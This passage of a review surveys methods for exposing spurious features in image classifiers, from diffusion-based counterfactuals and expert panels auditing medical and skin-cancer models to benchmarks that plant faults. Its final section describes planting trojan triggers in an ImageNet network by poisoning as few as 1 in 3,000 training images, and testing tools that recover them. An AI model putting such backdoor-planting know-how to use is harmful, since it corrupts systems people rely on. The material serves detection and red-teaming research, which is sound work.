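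Words can isolate attributes more precisely. DiffEx, a method by Kazimi and colleagues, uses a vision-language model to list attributes from a few images of a subject, arranged from general to specific. To test an attribute, DiffEx adds it to a set of photographs using an image editor based on a text-to-image diffusion model, then records the average score for the class. If "beard" scores highly enough, DiffEx tests "goatee" and other types of beard, and keeps those that score higher than "beard". This saves time, but DiffEx never tests a specific attribute if the general one above it scores too low.

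DiffEx needs no training and works on whole scenes, such as a street with modern or traditional buildings. For leaves and retinas, it reported attributes that StylEx had not found, including the colour of leaf veins. But all its attributes come from a list chosen by a language model, so it is a named-concept method. It also has no equivalent of StylEx's classifier term, so nothing ensures that its general-purpose image editor draws a retinal condition as it would appear in a real scan.

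Oueslati and colleagues give users more direct control by building a classifier into the diffusion model, with a layer of named concepts that users can switch on and off. Like other bottleneck models, their method explains the new classifier rather than an existing one.

### Editing features that nobody listed

In *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026) combine diffusion with features from a sparse autoencoder, so the search doesn't depend on a list of words. Their method, DiDAE, converts an image into an embedding from a general model such as CLIP. It then raises or lowers one feature to the most extreme value seen in a set of real images, and a diffusion model generates an image from the edited embedding. Because DiDAE doesn't follow the classifier's gradients, it produced about 14 counterfactual faces per second,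 compared with one every 50 seconds for SCE, the strongest gradient-based method they tested.

To find the features that matter to a particular classifier, DiDAE first fits a linear formula that predicts the classifier's answer from the features. It then uses the formula to choose which edits to draw. Suppose an image has a score of 2 for "freight car", the boundary with "passenger car" is at 0, and lowering a feature by 1 reduces the score by 0.5. The feature would have to fall by 4 for the score to reach 0. If it can fall by only 3 before it leaves the range found in real images, DiDAE skips the edit.

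It generates images for the remaining edits and runs the real classifier on them. An edit counts as a verified flip only if the classifier's answer changes and re-embedding the new image shows that the feature moved in the intended direction. For a classifier of fireboats and lifeboats, a feature automatically named "hertfordshire" was predicted to flip 309 images, but only 4 flips passed the check. For a feature representing jets of water, 92 of 444 predicted flips passed, which ranked it first.

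The researchers had planted the water jets as a spurious signal by using the same autoencoder feature to select the training images. The result confirms that the ranking works, but the autoencoder was certain to contain the feature. The freight-car classifier is a better example of discovery, because the researchers trained it on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Its top feature was named "bin", followed by "tracks" and graffiti. Earlier research had identified graffiti as a spurious signal for freight cars, but the dependence on tracks was a new finding.

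The edited images also showed that the feature names were inaccurate. The "bin" feature changed the body of the car, which is a legitimate reason to classify it as a freight car. The "tracks" feature represented a view straight down a railway line, often with no car in it, and the classifier labeled these empty tracks as a freight car. The usual gallery of images that activate a feature would probably not have shown this.

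The dependence on tracks caused few mistakes. The classifier misclassified 1 of 28 freight cars and 1 of 17 passenger cars that appeared with tracks. When the researchers retrained it on edited images with the correct labels, average accuracy across the groups rose from 96.4% to 97.2%. The first author had decided which features were spurious, so the experiment doesn't show whether an outsider would have made the same choices.

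DiDAE isolates attributes best when the images are similar. On portraits, it could change hair colour without changing the person's apparent sex, while an older diffusion method that moves straight towards the other class changed hair, sex and makeup together. On ImageNet, far fewer of the predicted flips still occurred once the images were generated, and adding "tracks" often rearranged the whole scene. Bender and colleagues suspect, but haven't tested, that this is because portraits vary smoothly from one to the next, while photographs of trains fall into separate groups with little in between.

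Flip rates can also mislead. On the portraits, SCE scored 96.5% and DiDAE 58.9% on a measure of flips that carry over to other models, but many of SCE's edits added masks or odd textures to the faces. Retraining the hair-colour classifier on the edited images removed 35.5% of its remaining error with DiDAE and 23.4% with SCE, which suggests that DiDAE's edits showed more of what had gone wrong. On simple artificial images of squares, SCE did better on the same retraining test, with 90.6% to DiDAE's 77.0%.

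A feature can appear in DiDAE's results only if the general model represents it, the autoencoder has isolated it and the diffusion model can draw it. The classifier can be built on a different model, as the freight-car classifier was. But if the classifier relies on a faint scanner pattern that CLIP doesn't represent, DiDAE can't edit that pattern.

### Searching without any photographs

All these methods start from real images, which an investigator may not have. *DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) needs only the classifier and some general-purpose models. It starts with a sentence such as "a picture of a … with … and …", and a language model fills in the blanks. A diffusion model generates an image from the sentence, and the classifier scores it. DEXTER then uses the gradient of the score to adjust the input that guides the language model's choice of words. It repeats this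 up to several thousand times, keeping a record of the words that have worked best so far.

For a classifier trained on Waterbirds, DEXTER found the words "fence", "woods", "jungle" and "backyard" for landbirds, and "seas", "sea", "lake" and "harbor" for waterbirds. These words describe backgrounds rather than birds, so DEXTER revealed the classifier's dependence on backgrounds without using any training images. For blond hair in CelebA, it found "woman" and "girl". Training a new classifier with these words instead of Bias-to-Text's keywords gave an accuracy of 91.3% on the worst group, slightly above the 90.4% with the keywords.

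They also tested DEXTER on 30 ImageNet classes, using a classifier trained to resist tiny, deliberate changes to its images. For the 15 classes where this classifier relied mainly on spurious signals, it recognised 63% of the images generated from DEXTER's sentences and 43% of those generated from the class name alone. For the 15 classes where it relied on the object itself, the figures were 88% and 86%. One would expect this if DEXTER had found the spurious signals, because the class name alone doesn't tell the diffusion model to include them.

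DEXTER can also turn its results into a written report. A vision-language model captions 50 of the generated images, and a language model summarises the captions and assesses whether the class is biased. To check that the reports describe the classifier rather than the language model's assumptions, Carnemolla and colleagues took the most prominent feature from each report and added it to a prompt containing the class name. The share of the resulting images that the classifier recognised rose from 65% to 81% on average. It rose for 20 of the 30 classes, stayed at 100% for seven and fell for three. The largest fall was for "rifle", where the report mentioned people in dark clothing.

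The researchers count the seven unchanged classes as successes, but these could not have improved, so 20 out of 23 is a fairer result. An improvement also doesn't prove that the classifier relies on the feature, because a more detailed prompt may just help the diffusion model draw the object more clearly.

The reports were less precise than the words. In one experiment, the researchers trained a classifier to distinguish people in their twenties from people in their fifties, using data in which most of the younger people were men. The report on the younger group first suggested biases in skin tone and facial features, which the researchers hadn't planted, and then mentioned that men were slightly overrepresented. Participants who knew about the planted bias gave this report 4.2 out of 5 for identifying it, but someone who didn't know would have had three possible biases to investigate.

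Finding the words takes about ten minutes per class on three high-end graphics cards, so covering all 1,000 ImageNet classes would take about a week. The captioning and the report add only seconds. Like other methods that use words, DEXTER is limited by its vocabulary, and it can find only what a general-purpose diffusion model can draw. It could suggest "woods" for a landbird, but it would probably miss a mark that appears only on one hospital's X-rays.

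## Having experts interpret generated images

A generated edit may show that wider vessels in the retina make a classifier more confident that a patient smokes, but a person still has to recognize them as vessels and work out what they have to do with smoking. Almost anyone could interpret an edited photograph of a husky, but interpreting a medical image like this one requires people who know what a normal retina looks like, how hospitals take the pictures and which patients end up in the dataset.

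Two teams have systematically had experts interpret generated images. In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2024) showed attributes found with StylEx to a panel from several professions. In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023) had two dermatologists compare images generated for five skin-cancer classifiers. Neither team started from a list of visual features to test.

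### From a classifier to a panel

Lang and colleagues studied eight classifiers. Three used photographs of the front of the eye to detect cataracts, low haemoglobin and poorly controlled blood sugar. Three used photographs of the retina to predict smoking, high blood pressure and sex. The last two used chest X-rays, one to detect abnormalities and the other to predict whether patients had described themselves as Black. Doctors can recognise a cataract in a photograph but aren't taught to read haemoglobin levels from one.

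The first stage is to train a classifier and check that it has learned something. The researchers measured this with the AUC, which is the probability that the classifier scores a random positive image above a random negative one. Guessing gives 50%, and they aimed for roughly 80% or more. The cataract classifier reached 87.3%, but the classifiers for smoking and blood sugar reached only about 70%.

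The second stage is to train StylEx's generator to suit the classifier. Most of the classifiers also predicted the patient's sex and whether they were over 60, so the researchers could see whether an attribute changed those predictions too.

In the third stage, the search, Lang and colleagues started with 5,952 style coordinates and discarded the first 2,048, which tended to make coarse, unrealistic changes. They moved each remaining coordinate up and down by four standard deviations in 1,000 images. A coordinate passed if it changed the classifier's output by more than 0.15 in a consistent direction in enough images, usually about 10% of the images in both classes or 20% in one. The researchers adjusted these percentages by hand to keep the list short. A feature that determined the classification in only 3% of images would therefore have failed.

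Across the eight classifiers, 42 attributes passed. The fourth stage is to show them to the panel. For the eye images, the panel was two ophthalmologists, two machine-learning engineers, two researchers who study social influences on health, a specialist in how people use computers, and a scientist with experience across medical fields. A radiologist replaced the ophthalmologists for the X-rays.

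The panel members saw five animated images per attribute, along with the changes in the classifier's output. The clinicians described what was changing, and the social scientists added their interpretations after reading the clinicians' notes. Everyone reviewed all the notes and searched the literature in their own field before meeting. They didn't have to agree, and they recorded competing explanations when more than one seemed plausible.

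The panel had time for only 15 of the 42 attributes. One expert in each field chose them, based partly on whether the change was easy to see, whether it duplicated another attribute and whether it looked physiologically plausible.

### Known signs, confounders and possible discoveries

One attribute of the cataract classifier added pale spokes running from the edge of the lens towards its centre. Ophthalmologists know these as a sign of one type of cataract. This shows that the procedure can find a real sign that nobody had listed in advance, but it doesn't make the more surprising attributes any more likely to be real.

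For low haemoglobin, one attribute made the eyeliner on the upper lid thicker and darker. The same change raised the predicted probability that the patient was female. Women tend to have lower haemoglobin than men and are more likely to wear eyeliner, so the panel suspected a confounder, a factor that makes the feature and the condition appear together because it is related to both.

An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose that 12% of 500 women and 4% of 500 men have low haemoglobin, and that 200 of the women and none of the men wear eyeliner. If eyeliner has nothing to do with haemoglobin among women, 24 of the 200 wearers (12%) have low haemoglobin, compared with 56 of the other 800 people (7%). A classifier could therefore improve its predictions by detecting eyeliner. Comparing wearers with non-wearers among women alone would show that eyeliner doesn't help predict low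 haemoglobin once sex is known. The panel proposed repeating the analysis separately by sex.

A possible discovery came from the blood-sugar classifier, whose output rose as the edge of the eyelid became paler. The panel suggested that the paleness could be a subtle sign of disease in the meibomian glands, which line the eyelid and produce oil. Earlier studies had found that this disease was more common in people with diabetes. However, every patient in this dataset had diabetes, and the classifier had to pick out those with poorly controlled blood sugar. The explanation therefore works only if the gland disease also varies with blood sugar among people with diabetes. The panel also listed other possible causes of the paleness, including medication, irritants and makeup.

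For some attributes, the experts could see the image change in the animation but could not describe the change clearly or explain why it mattered. Such an attribute might be an artefact of the generator, or a real feature that has no medical name. Choosing attributes partly for clarity makes a panel less likely to discuss either kind, so an investigator looking for unknown faults should record the unclear attributes and how strongly they affect the classifier.

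### Explanations that come too easily

An expert can often explain a result whichever way it turns out. Another attribute of the blood-sugar classifier thickened the corneal arcus, a pale ring around the cornea that becomes more common with age. Before the medical experts knew which way the classifier's output moved, they reasoned that a thicker ring should raise the prediction because older patients would have worse blood sugar, but the thicker ring lowered it.

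The panel then proposed that the patients with the worst disease had left the screening programme for treatment elsewhere, so the older patients who remained were unusually healthy. Lang and colleagues checked this against plots of blood sugar and eye disease by age, which gave it more support than the first explanation had.

Something similar happened with the classifier that predicted race. Its output for "Black" fell when the collarbones appeared higher in the X-ray. Collarbones look higher when staff take the X-ray from the front, usually with the patient in bed, than when they take it from behind a standing patient. Black patients in the United States have higher hospitalisation rates, so the panel expected high collarbones to raise the prediction. In this dataset, though, staff took 75.9% of White patients' X-rays from the front, compared with 68.9% of Black patients'. Lang and Cole-Lewis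 (2024), in a summary with the same title as the study, point out that this difference fits the lower output for high collarbones.

The match makes the explanation plausible but doesn't explain most of the classifier's success. Based on these counts, a classifier that used only the direction of the X-ray would have an AUC of about 53%, while the real one reached 96.1%.

Even the description of an attribute can be wrong. In the 2023 preprint, the results section links darker, overexposed chest X-rays to a prediction of "abnormal", while the abstract links the prediction to underexposure. The published version contains the same contradiction. The mistake may have arisen because more exposure makes an X-ray darker but an ordinary photograph lighter. "Darker" is probably correct, since the panel's notes describe the images as both darker and overexposed. Tests of the finding should include both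 lightened and darkened versions of real X-rays.

### Auditing five skin-cancer classifiers

DeGrave and colleagues studied classifiers that distinguish melanoma from harmless lesions that resemble it. Two of these, Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection (SSCD), are smartphone apps. DeepDerm and ModelDerm come from academic research, and SIIM-ISIC is a smaller version of a competition winner. The researchers extracted the apps' networks from their Android files. They could not audit some other systems because the method needs the classifier's gradients and the developers declined to share their networks.

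In principle, TCAV could have been used to test known signs of melanoma, as Kim and colleagues did for diabetic retinopathy. DeGrave (2024) rejects TCAV in *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI*, partly because of doubts about its assumption that each concept is well represented by a vector.

They instead adapted an earlier method called Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration, which trains a GAN to edit an image until the classifier gives a requested score. In simplified form, the generator minimises

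$$L = L_{\text{real}} + L_{\text{score}} + 3L_{\text{cycle}}.$$

The first term favours realistic images, and the second favours images that get the requested score. The third requires the generator to be able to turn an edited image back into the original, which discourages unnecessary changes. The weight suggested for this term in the original method was 100, but the researchers reduced it to 3 to balance similarity to the original against visible changes.

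The new version also changes what counts as realistic. For example, the images that a classifier labels malignant may often show wrinkled skin, even though the classifier ignores wrinkles. The earlier method compared edited "malignant" images with real images that received a similar score, so the generator could learn to add wrinkles. The new version compares them with real images of any score, which no longer rewards the generator for adding wrinkles.

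The generator produced a benign and a malignant version of each original photograph. Comparing these two versions with each other, instead of with the original, avoids mistaking a flaw the generator adds to every image for something the classifier uses.

### What the dermatologists recorded

The researchers kept a pair of images only if the classifier put the two in different classes and neither dermatologist saw serious artefacts. An original image also had to give acceptable pairs for all five classifiers. This left 92 ordinary photographs and 100 dermoscopic images, which doctors take through a magnifying instrument.

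Each dermatologist then examined the pairs without knowing which classifier they came from or which image the classifier had called malignant. They chose the image that looked more like melanoma, then listed every difference they noticed. For the first 100 pairs, they wrote the differences in their own words. The researchers grouped these descriptions into a list to speed up the remaining work, but the dermatologists could still add new descriptions.

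The score for a difference in a given direction is the share of these judgements in which the experts reported it. For example, two dermatologists who each judge 100 pairs make 200 judgements. If they report darker pigment in the malignant image 110 times and in the benign image 20 times, the scores are 0.55 and 0.10. The researchers treated a direction as predominant if its score was more than twice that of the opposite direction.

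All five classifiers responded to darker pigment in the lesion, the difference the dermatologists noted most often. Four treated it as a sign of melanoma, as dermatologists do. The fifth, ModelDerm, did the same on ordinary photographs but treated darker pigment as benign on dermoscopic images, which were not in its training data. Several classifiers also used other signs that dermatologists recognise, such as an irregular pigment network, several colours in one lesion, or a blue-white veil.

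The skin around the lesion also affected the predictions. Hair in dermoscopic images usually pushed the classifiers towards "benign", and skin grooves did the same for Scanoma and ModelDerm. Brown spots pushed some classifiers towards "benign" and others towards "malignant". These features carry some information, because they can indicate the patient's age, sun exposure or the part of the body. But a pink tint across the whole image also changed the predictions, and DeGrave and colleagues consider a dependence on lighting or colour balance almost certainly undesirable.

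Darker surrounding skin was the second most common difference in ordinary photographs and consistently appeared in the malignant versions. It was most prominent for SIIM-ISIC, which was trained only on images of light skin. The generated images can't show whether the classifiers respond to skin tone or to poor lighting, since both affect how dark the skin looks. Either response could cause more false alarms for patients with dark skin.

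The frequencies are a poor measure of how much a feature matters. Experts can easily notice a dramatic change in colour that barely affects the score, but may miss a faint change in texture that affects it greatly. A feature also appears more often if it applies to more of the images or if the generator draws it well.

### Checking the dermatologists' findings

Because a generated edit can change several things at once, DeGrave and colleagues tested the pink tint separately by shifting the colours of 20,260 dermoscopic images and rerunning the classifiers. Pinker images received more benign scores from DeepDerm and more malignant scores from Scanoma, which matched the directions the dermatologists had recorded. The largest change was a fall of 0.17 in DeepDerm's output.

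This is strong evidence for the tint because the test used real images and no generator. The researchers conclude that it validates the attributes in general, but the test covers only the attribute that is easiest to change. They had no reliable way to add an irregular pigment network or remove skin grooves without changing the rest of the image. They also retrained a generator and found that the same attributes changed again. This makes it less likely that the first result was an accident of training, but it wouldn't expose a bias that all generators share.

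An investigator can sometimes make a physical change to the patient instead of editing the image. DeGrave describes a study in which researchers compared an approved skin-cancer classifier's output before and after someone drew on the skin with surgical ink. They found that the output depended partly on the ink.

Agreement with experts is a different and weaker check, because a classifier can respond to signs that experts recognize and still weigh them badly. Scanoma agreed most closely with the dermatologists about which image looked more malignant, but other classifiers were better at detecting melanoma.

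### What an attribute is evidence for

A successful edit supports the claim that making the eyelid paler raises the classifier's prediction of high blood sugar. An edited photograph can't show whether patients with high blood sugar really have paler eyelids, or whether blood sugar causes the paleness. Lang and colleagues stress that their method wasn't designed to establish causes.

To test the proposed sign, researchers could have people who don't know the patients' blood sugar rate eyelid paleness in new, unedited photographs. They would then need to compare patients matched for age, sex, medication and makeup. If paleness were no longer associated with blood sugar, the sign would have no medical value, but the original classifier might still rely on it.

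Earlier research on the retina shows why both questions matter. Classifiers can predict a patient's sex from a retinal photograph, which is hard for doctors. DeGrave describes a follow-up study that measured features chosen by people and used them to predict sex with a simple model. Some of the features helped the model predict sex, so they differ between the sexes. But they accounted for only part of the classifiers' accuracy, and it remained unclear whether the classifiers used them at all.

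### How expectations return

Neither team gave its experts a list of concepts, but the experts still had concepts from their own fields. An ophthalmologist who sees the edge of an eyelid turn white may call it "pallor", which suggests a disease, while an engineer might call it "a brighter line" and wonder about the camera flash. In Lang and colleagues' procedure, the clinicians gave their descriptions first, which could influence everyone who read them.

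A mixed panel can partly correct for this. The machine-learning researchers first described the eyeliner attribute as "eye makeup". The medical expert connected it to sex. Others noticed that only black eyeliner was changing and asked whether the result would hold for other colours or darker skin.

DeGrave and colleagues reduced bias by hiding the classifier's answers from the dermatologists, but their first question may have encouraged the dermatologists to look for signs of melanoma. The list of differences could also have made familiar features easier to report than new ones. The researchers acknowledge that human biases may keep people from noticing patterns peculiar to a classifier. Agreement between two dermatologists would not rule this out, because people with similar training might overlook the same pattern.

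### What the work costs

Lang and colleagues used datasets of between 119,092 and 282,604 images, and training took eight days on four of Google's specialised AI chips. DeGrave and colleagues used less data, training some of their generators on 889 photographs, but a third collection of 282 was too small. They needed a separate generator for each combination of classifier and image type, ten in all. Each took between a week and a month to train on one graphics card, so training them one after another would take at least ten weeks.

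The dermatologists needed about half an hour for 20 pairs. The 192 photographs and five classifiers gave 960 pairs, or about 24 hours of work for each dermatologist, not counting the screening for artefacts. That is a reasonable amount of time for a medical product, but the number of photographs limits what the experts can find. A feature that matters in 1 image out of 100 would appear in only about two of the 192 photographs. DeGrave and colleagues warn that their audit provides little information about rare features, such as the coloured patches that appear in some skin images.

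## Testing whether a method reveals a fault nobody suspects

The dermatologists who audited five skin-cancer classifiers found several questionable features, but nobody can say how many they missed, because there is no complete list of the features those classifiers use. To measure what a method misses, researchers can train a known fault into a classifier and check whether the method exposes it.

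The result depends heavily on what users already know. Users who have heard that a hospital tag may affect the classifier's output only need to confirm it, so the test measures control. Otherwise, the method has to draw their attention to the tag, and the test measures breadth.

### Planting a fault and checking that it took

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) imagine an engineer who receives a finished classifier for knee arthritis and does not know that it relies on a hospital tag. They built classifiers with this kind of fault for three tasks: judging a child's stage of development from a hand X-ray, grading arthritis from a knee X-ray, and recognising ten breeds of dog. They added a signal (a hospital tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background) to the training images of one class only.

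A classifier trained on these images might still ignore the signal. To check, the researchers took images that lacked the signal and that the classifier did not assign to the affected class $j$, then added the signal and counted how many changed to that class:

$$\text{spurious score} = P(\text{class } j \text{ with the signal} \mid \text{another class without it}).$$

If adding the tag changes the classifier's prediction to "pre-puberty" for 180 out of 200 such hand X-rays, the score is 0.9. The researchers called a classifier spurious if it scored above 0.85, and normal if it scored below 0.1 for every signal and class. The experiment therefore tests only very strong dependence, which should be the easiest kind to detect.

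They then compared explanations of the two kinds of classifier using three measures.

| Measure | What it compares | Meaning of a high value |
|---|---|---|
| Known Spurious Signal Detection (K-SSD) | The spurious classifier's explanation of an image with the signal, and an ideal explanation that marks only the signal | The method shows a known signal |
| Cause for Concern (CCM) | The spurious and normal classifiers' explanations of images without the signal | Nothing looks wrong to someone who has no image with the signal |
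| False Alarm (FAM) | The spurious and normal classifiers' explanations of images with the signal | A normal classifier looks spurious |

For heatmaps, K-SSD measures visual similarity, with identical maps scoring 1. Four heatmap methods scored between 0.65 and 0.81 with the tag on hand X-rays, but only 0.13 to 0.21 with the blur. The maps also highlighted the tag for normal classifiers, which ignored it. Their similarity to an ideal map of the tag was between 0.46 and 0.61.

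The CCM values are harder to interpret. Three of the four methods scored 0.35 to 0.39 on hand X-rays without the tag, which the researchers count as weak similarity by their own rule of thumb, so the two classifiers' maps did differ. The researchers conclude that the maps would not alert anyone to the fault. They may be right, since an engineer would not know which differences to worry about, but the CCM values alone can't establish this because two normal classifiers might also produce maps that differ this much.

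### What TCAV detected

TCAV measures how consistently a supplied concept raises a class's score. To compare sets of these scores, Adebayo and colleagues used a statistical test of whether two sets could come from the same distribution. Their concepts for the hand X-rays were the signals and the parts a radiologist inspects, such as the wrist and finger joints. A radiologist marked these parts in 325 images per concept.

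When the researchers supplied the tag or the stripes as a concept, TCAV revealed the classifier's dependence on it. TCAV did not reveal dependence on the blur, even when they supplied the blur as a concept. When they tested only the parts of the hand, they found no significant difference between the scores for the spurious and normal classifiers. The scores may still have differed, but a classifier can learn to use a tag without responding very differently to wrists.

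Adebayo and colleagues also conclude that TCAV is less prone to false alarms than heatmaps, but their evidence is unclear. They report no significant difference on FAM, which by their definition would mean that a normal classifier looks like a spurious one.

They tested just the first step of ACE, an exploratory method that cuts images into segments and then clusters them. The segmentation isolated the tag in only 25% of the images that contained it, and did not work for the stripes or the blur. ACE's clean-up, which drops rare groups, would probably discard a tag found in so few images.

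### Whether people rejected the faulty classifier

The researchers then asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Only some participants had heard that the classifier might rely on spurious signals. Participants saw heatmaps from a method called SmoothGrad, TCAV scores, the training images that had most influenced a prediction, or the predictions alone. The table gives the median ratings.

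| Explanation | Normal, no hint | Normal, with hint | Spurious, no hint | Spurious, with hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Without a hint, no explanation led participants to reject the spurious classifier. With a hint, only TCAV did, and only when the spurious signal was visible, as the tag and stripes were. This is close to the best result one could expect from a named-concept method, since it worked when someone knew which concept to test for.

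Even without a hint, all three explanations lowered the median rating of the spurious classifier from 4 to 3, and the researchers mark these results as statistically significant. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and participants who saw influential training images also gave the normal classifier a 3. Some people may have become more cautious without knowing what was wrong.

A recommendation is also an indirect measure of whether someone has found a fault. Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, report that people in their pilot studies judged a model fit for deployment even when they knew it was biased. The participants' experience may have mattered too, since only 51 of the 200 described themselves as machine-learning researchers or practitioners, and 52 had no familiarity with the subject. The study is good evidence that these explanations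 don't make an unexpected fault obvious, but weaker evidence of what a specialist could find in a week.

### Information that people cannot see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied to this study in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, whose full title says that some explanations "may be effective" for finding unknown spurious signals. They object that the study's three measures have no clear zero point and use different units for different methods. To demonstrate this, they invented two heatmap methods, one that always marks the right region and one that produces pure noise. On CCM, the perfect method scored 0.991 and the noise method scored 0.996. On K-SSD, they scored 1.000 and 0.965. Someone who saw only the noise method's scores could not tell that its maps were worthless.

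The Explainer Divergence Score (EDS) replaces the person with a second classifier, here called the detector. The detector receives one explanation and predicts whether it came from a spurious or a clean model. The EDS is the share of correct predictions on explanations from models not used in the detector's training, so 0.5 means it found no useful information. The perfect heatmaps scored 0.823 and the noise scored 0.512.

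The idea comes from information theory. If the detector is as good as possible, its average error in bits is

$$\ell = 1 - D_{\text{JS}}(E_{\text{spurious}}, E_{\text{clean}}),$$

where $E_{\text{spurious}}$ and $E_{\text{clean}}$ are the distributions of explanations from the two kinds of model. The Jensen–Shannon divergence $D_{\text{JS}}$ is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all. Real detectors were not good enough for this equation to hold, so the researchers settled for accuracy.

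Real explanations were tested on two collections of simple artificial shapes, using three signals: a small square, a stripe, and noise over the whole image. For each signal, 100 spurious and 100 clean models were trained. The detector was trained on 70 of each and tested on the remaining 30 of each.

| Explanation | dSprites, square | dSprites, stripe | dSprites, noise | 3dshapes, square | 3dshapes, stripe | 3dshapes, noise |
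|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps | 79.9% | 83.1% | 71.7% | 100% | 99.6% | 98.7% |
| Influential training images | 88.7% | 88.1% | 79.5% | 67.5% | 86.7% | 70.3% |
| Concepts | 71.5% | 70.7% | 74.4% | 59.5% | 72.0% | 56.9% |

Most surprisingly, on 3dshapes the detector could still identify a spurious model at least 98% of the time from heatmaps of images that neither contained the signal nor belonged to the affected class, although these heatmaps show nothing that a person would recognise as a warning. The concepts were the least informative overall, but this result is not for TCAV. Cardozo and colleagues used CME, which predicts from a model's activations whether each concept is present.

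The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest. Adebayo and colleagues asked whether people notice the fault, while EDS measures whether the explanation contains any trace of it. Both could be right if the explanation contains a trace that people can't interpret.

The reply also uses the word "unknown" loosely. The detector learned from 140 models with known labels and had to recognise the same signal in new models, which gave it far more help than a hint would. An engineer with one suspicious classifier has no such collection, and couldn't make one without knowing which signal to plant. The detector may also have picked up some incidental difference between models trained on altered images and models trained on ordinary ones. Cardozo and colleagues suggest looking for ways to bring out the hidden information. Until someone finds one, a high EDS doesn't mean that an investigator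 would find the fault.

### Faults that no available image contains

In all these experiments, the signal was in the training images, so an engineer with access to them could have found it. But a classifier can also fail because of something that appears in none of the available images. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) point out that a method that analyses a dataset can only reveal features in that dataset. They instead studied methods that create images from scratch, which they call feature synthesis.

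The researchers planted 12 faults, known as trojans, in a network trained on ImageNet. Each trojan makes the network give an unrelated answer when a specific trigger is present. The researchers planted them by continuing the network's training with some images altered or relabelled, as few as 1 in 3,000 for each trigger.

| Kind of trigger | Example | How often the triggers worked |
|---|---|---|
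| Patch | A smiley face makes any image a "bullfrog" | 92–98% |
| Style | An elephant-skin texture makes any image "ice cream" | 82–100% |
| Natural object | A fork makes any image a "cicada" | 31–43% |

Half of the patches and styles worked on only one class. For example, a strawberry made the network label a red wolf as a goose but was not supposed to affect images of other classes. The natural objects are the most realistic triggers, because a network could easily learn such an association from ordinary photographs.

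The researchers first gave 16 heatmap methods images that already contained the patches. Only one, occlusion, consistently located the patches better than a program that simply marks edges. Occlusion covers parts of the image and records how the output changes.

### Creating an image of the trigger

The simplest kind of feature synthesis is feature visualisation. It starts with a meaningless image and adjusts it, step by step, to make

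$$z_k(x) - R(x)$$

as large as possible, where $z_k(x)$ is the logit of class $k$ for image $x$, and $R(x)$ is a penalty that discourages meaningless patterns. If forks raise the cicada logit, fork-like shapes may appear in the image. So may the wings and legs of real cicadas, which raise it too. A variant of the method tries to activate neurons inside the network instead.

Other methods paste a small patch into many photographs at random positions and adjust it until the network gives the target answer wherever the patch appears. A patch made by adjusting individual pixels often looks like coloured noise, so some methods instead adjust an image generator that draws the patch, which makes recognisable objects more likely. One version produces a single patch at a time, while another retrains the generator to produce many.

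Even these patches can be hard to describe, so Casper and colleagues developed a method called SNAFUE that replaces them with real pictures. It compares the network's activations for the generated patches with its activations for 265,457 natural images. It takes the 300 closest matches, leaving out any that the network associates with the target class. It then pastes these pictures into photographs and keeps the ten that most increase the network's confidence in the target class.

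SNAFUE also found faults that nobody had planted. In one network, pictures of cats caused envelopes to be misclassified as cartons, and pictures of young children caused tandem bicycles to be misclassified as tricycles. These results are useful because they came from tests with real pictures, although a person still had to notice what the pictures had in common.

### Choosing among eight answers

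The researchers tested seven existing methods and two new ones with 1,000 people. Nine groups of 100 each saw ten images per trojan from a single method, and a tenth group saw the images from all nine. For each trojan, participants chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up to the study, reports that the best single method helped participants find the trigger 49% of the time on average. If everyone who didn't recognise the trigger guessed at random, participants using that method recognised it about 42% of the time. The group that saw all nine methods did best, though not by a significant margin.

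None of the methods worked for the styles, even though the styles fooled the network at least as reliably as most of the other triggers. Four of the methods could produce only small patches, which are poorly suited to showing a change to the whole image. But feature visualisation, which fills the whole image, also failed.

The test was easier than a real search in two ways. Participants chose from a list of names, so they could match a vague shape to "fork" without having to think of the word themselves. The methods were also given the target class and, where it mattered, the class of the original image. Without this information, an investigator would have to search all 1,000 classes, and a trigger like the strawberry could involve any of 999,000 pairs of original and target classes. Casper and colleagues add that trojans tend to create unusually strong associations, so ordinary faults may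 be harder to find.

Neither this study nor the one with the hospital tags compares named-concept methods with exploratory ones. TCAV was not among the nine methods, and neither study included StylEx, which searches for edits to real photographs that change a classifier's answer. The two studies' success rates can't be compared, because one task was to rate a classifier for deployment and the other was to choose from eight triggers. Their results agree most clearly that blurs and changes of style, which alter the look of a large area without adding an object, are hard to find.

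### Naming a trigger without a list

The follow-up competition removed the list of answers. The organisers challenged entrants to beat the record of 49% and to identify four secret natural objects. The table shows the entrants' guesses, with the wrong ones in italics.

| Entry | Spoon, target "lawn mower" | Carrot, target "drum" | Chair, target "coho salmon" | Potted plant, target "punching bag" |
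|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextCAVs | spoon | carrot | chair | potted plant |
| RFLA-Gen2 | wooden spoon | carrot | chair | flowerpot |
| FEUD | spoon | *basket* | chair | potted plant |
| Prototype Generation | spoon | carrot | chair | *Christmas tree* |
| SNAFUE | spoon | *barrel* | *white dog* | *boxing gloves* |

RFLA-Gen2 is an improved version of the method that retrains an image generator, and it also set a new record in the multiple-choice test. FEUD creates a rough image of the trigger, describes it with a vision-language model, and uses a diffusion model to draw it more clearly. The guess of boxing gloves shows how a search can go wrong. Anyone would expect boxing gloves to go with punching bags, and that association obscured the planted fault.

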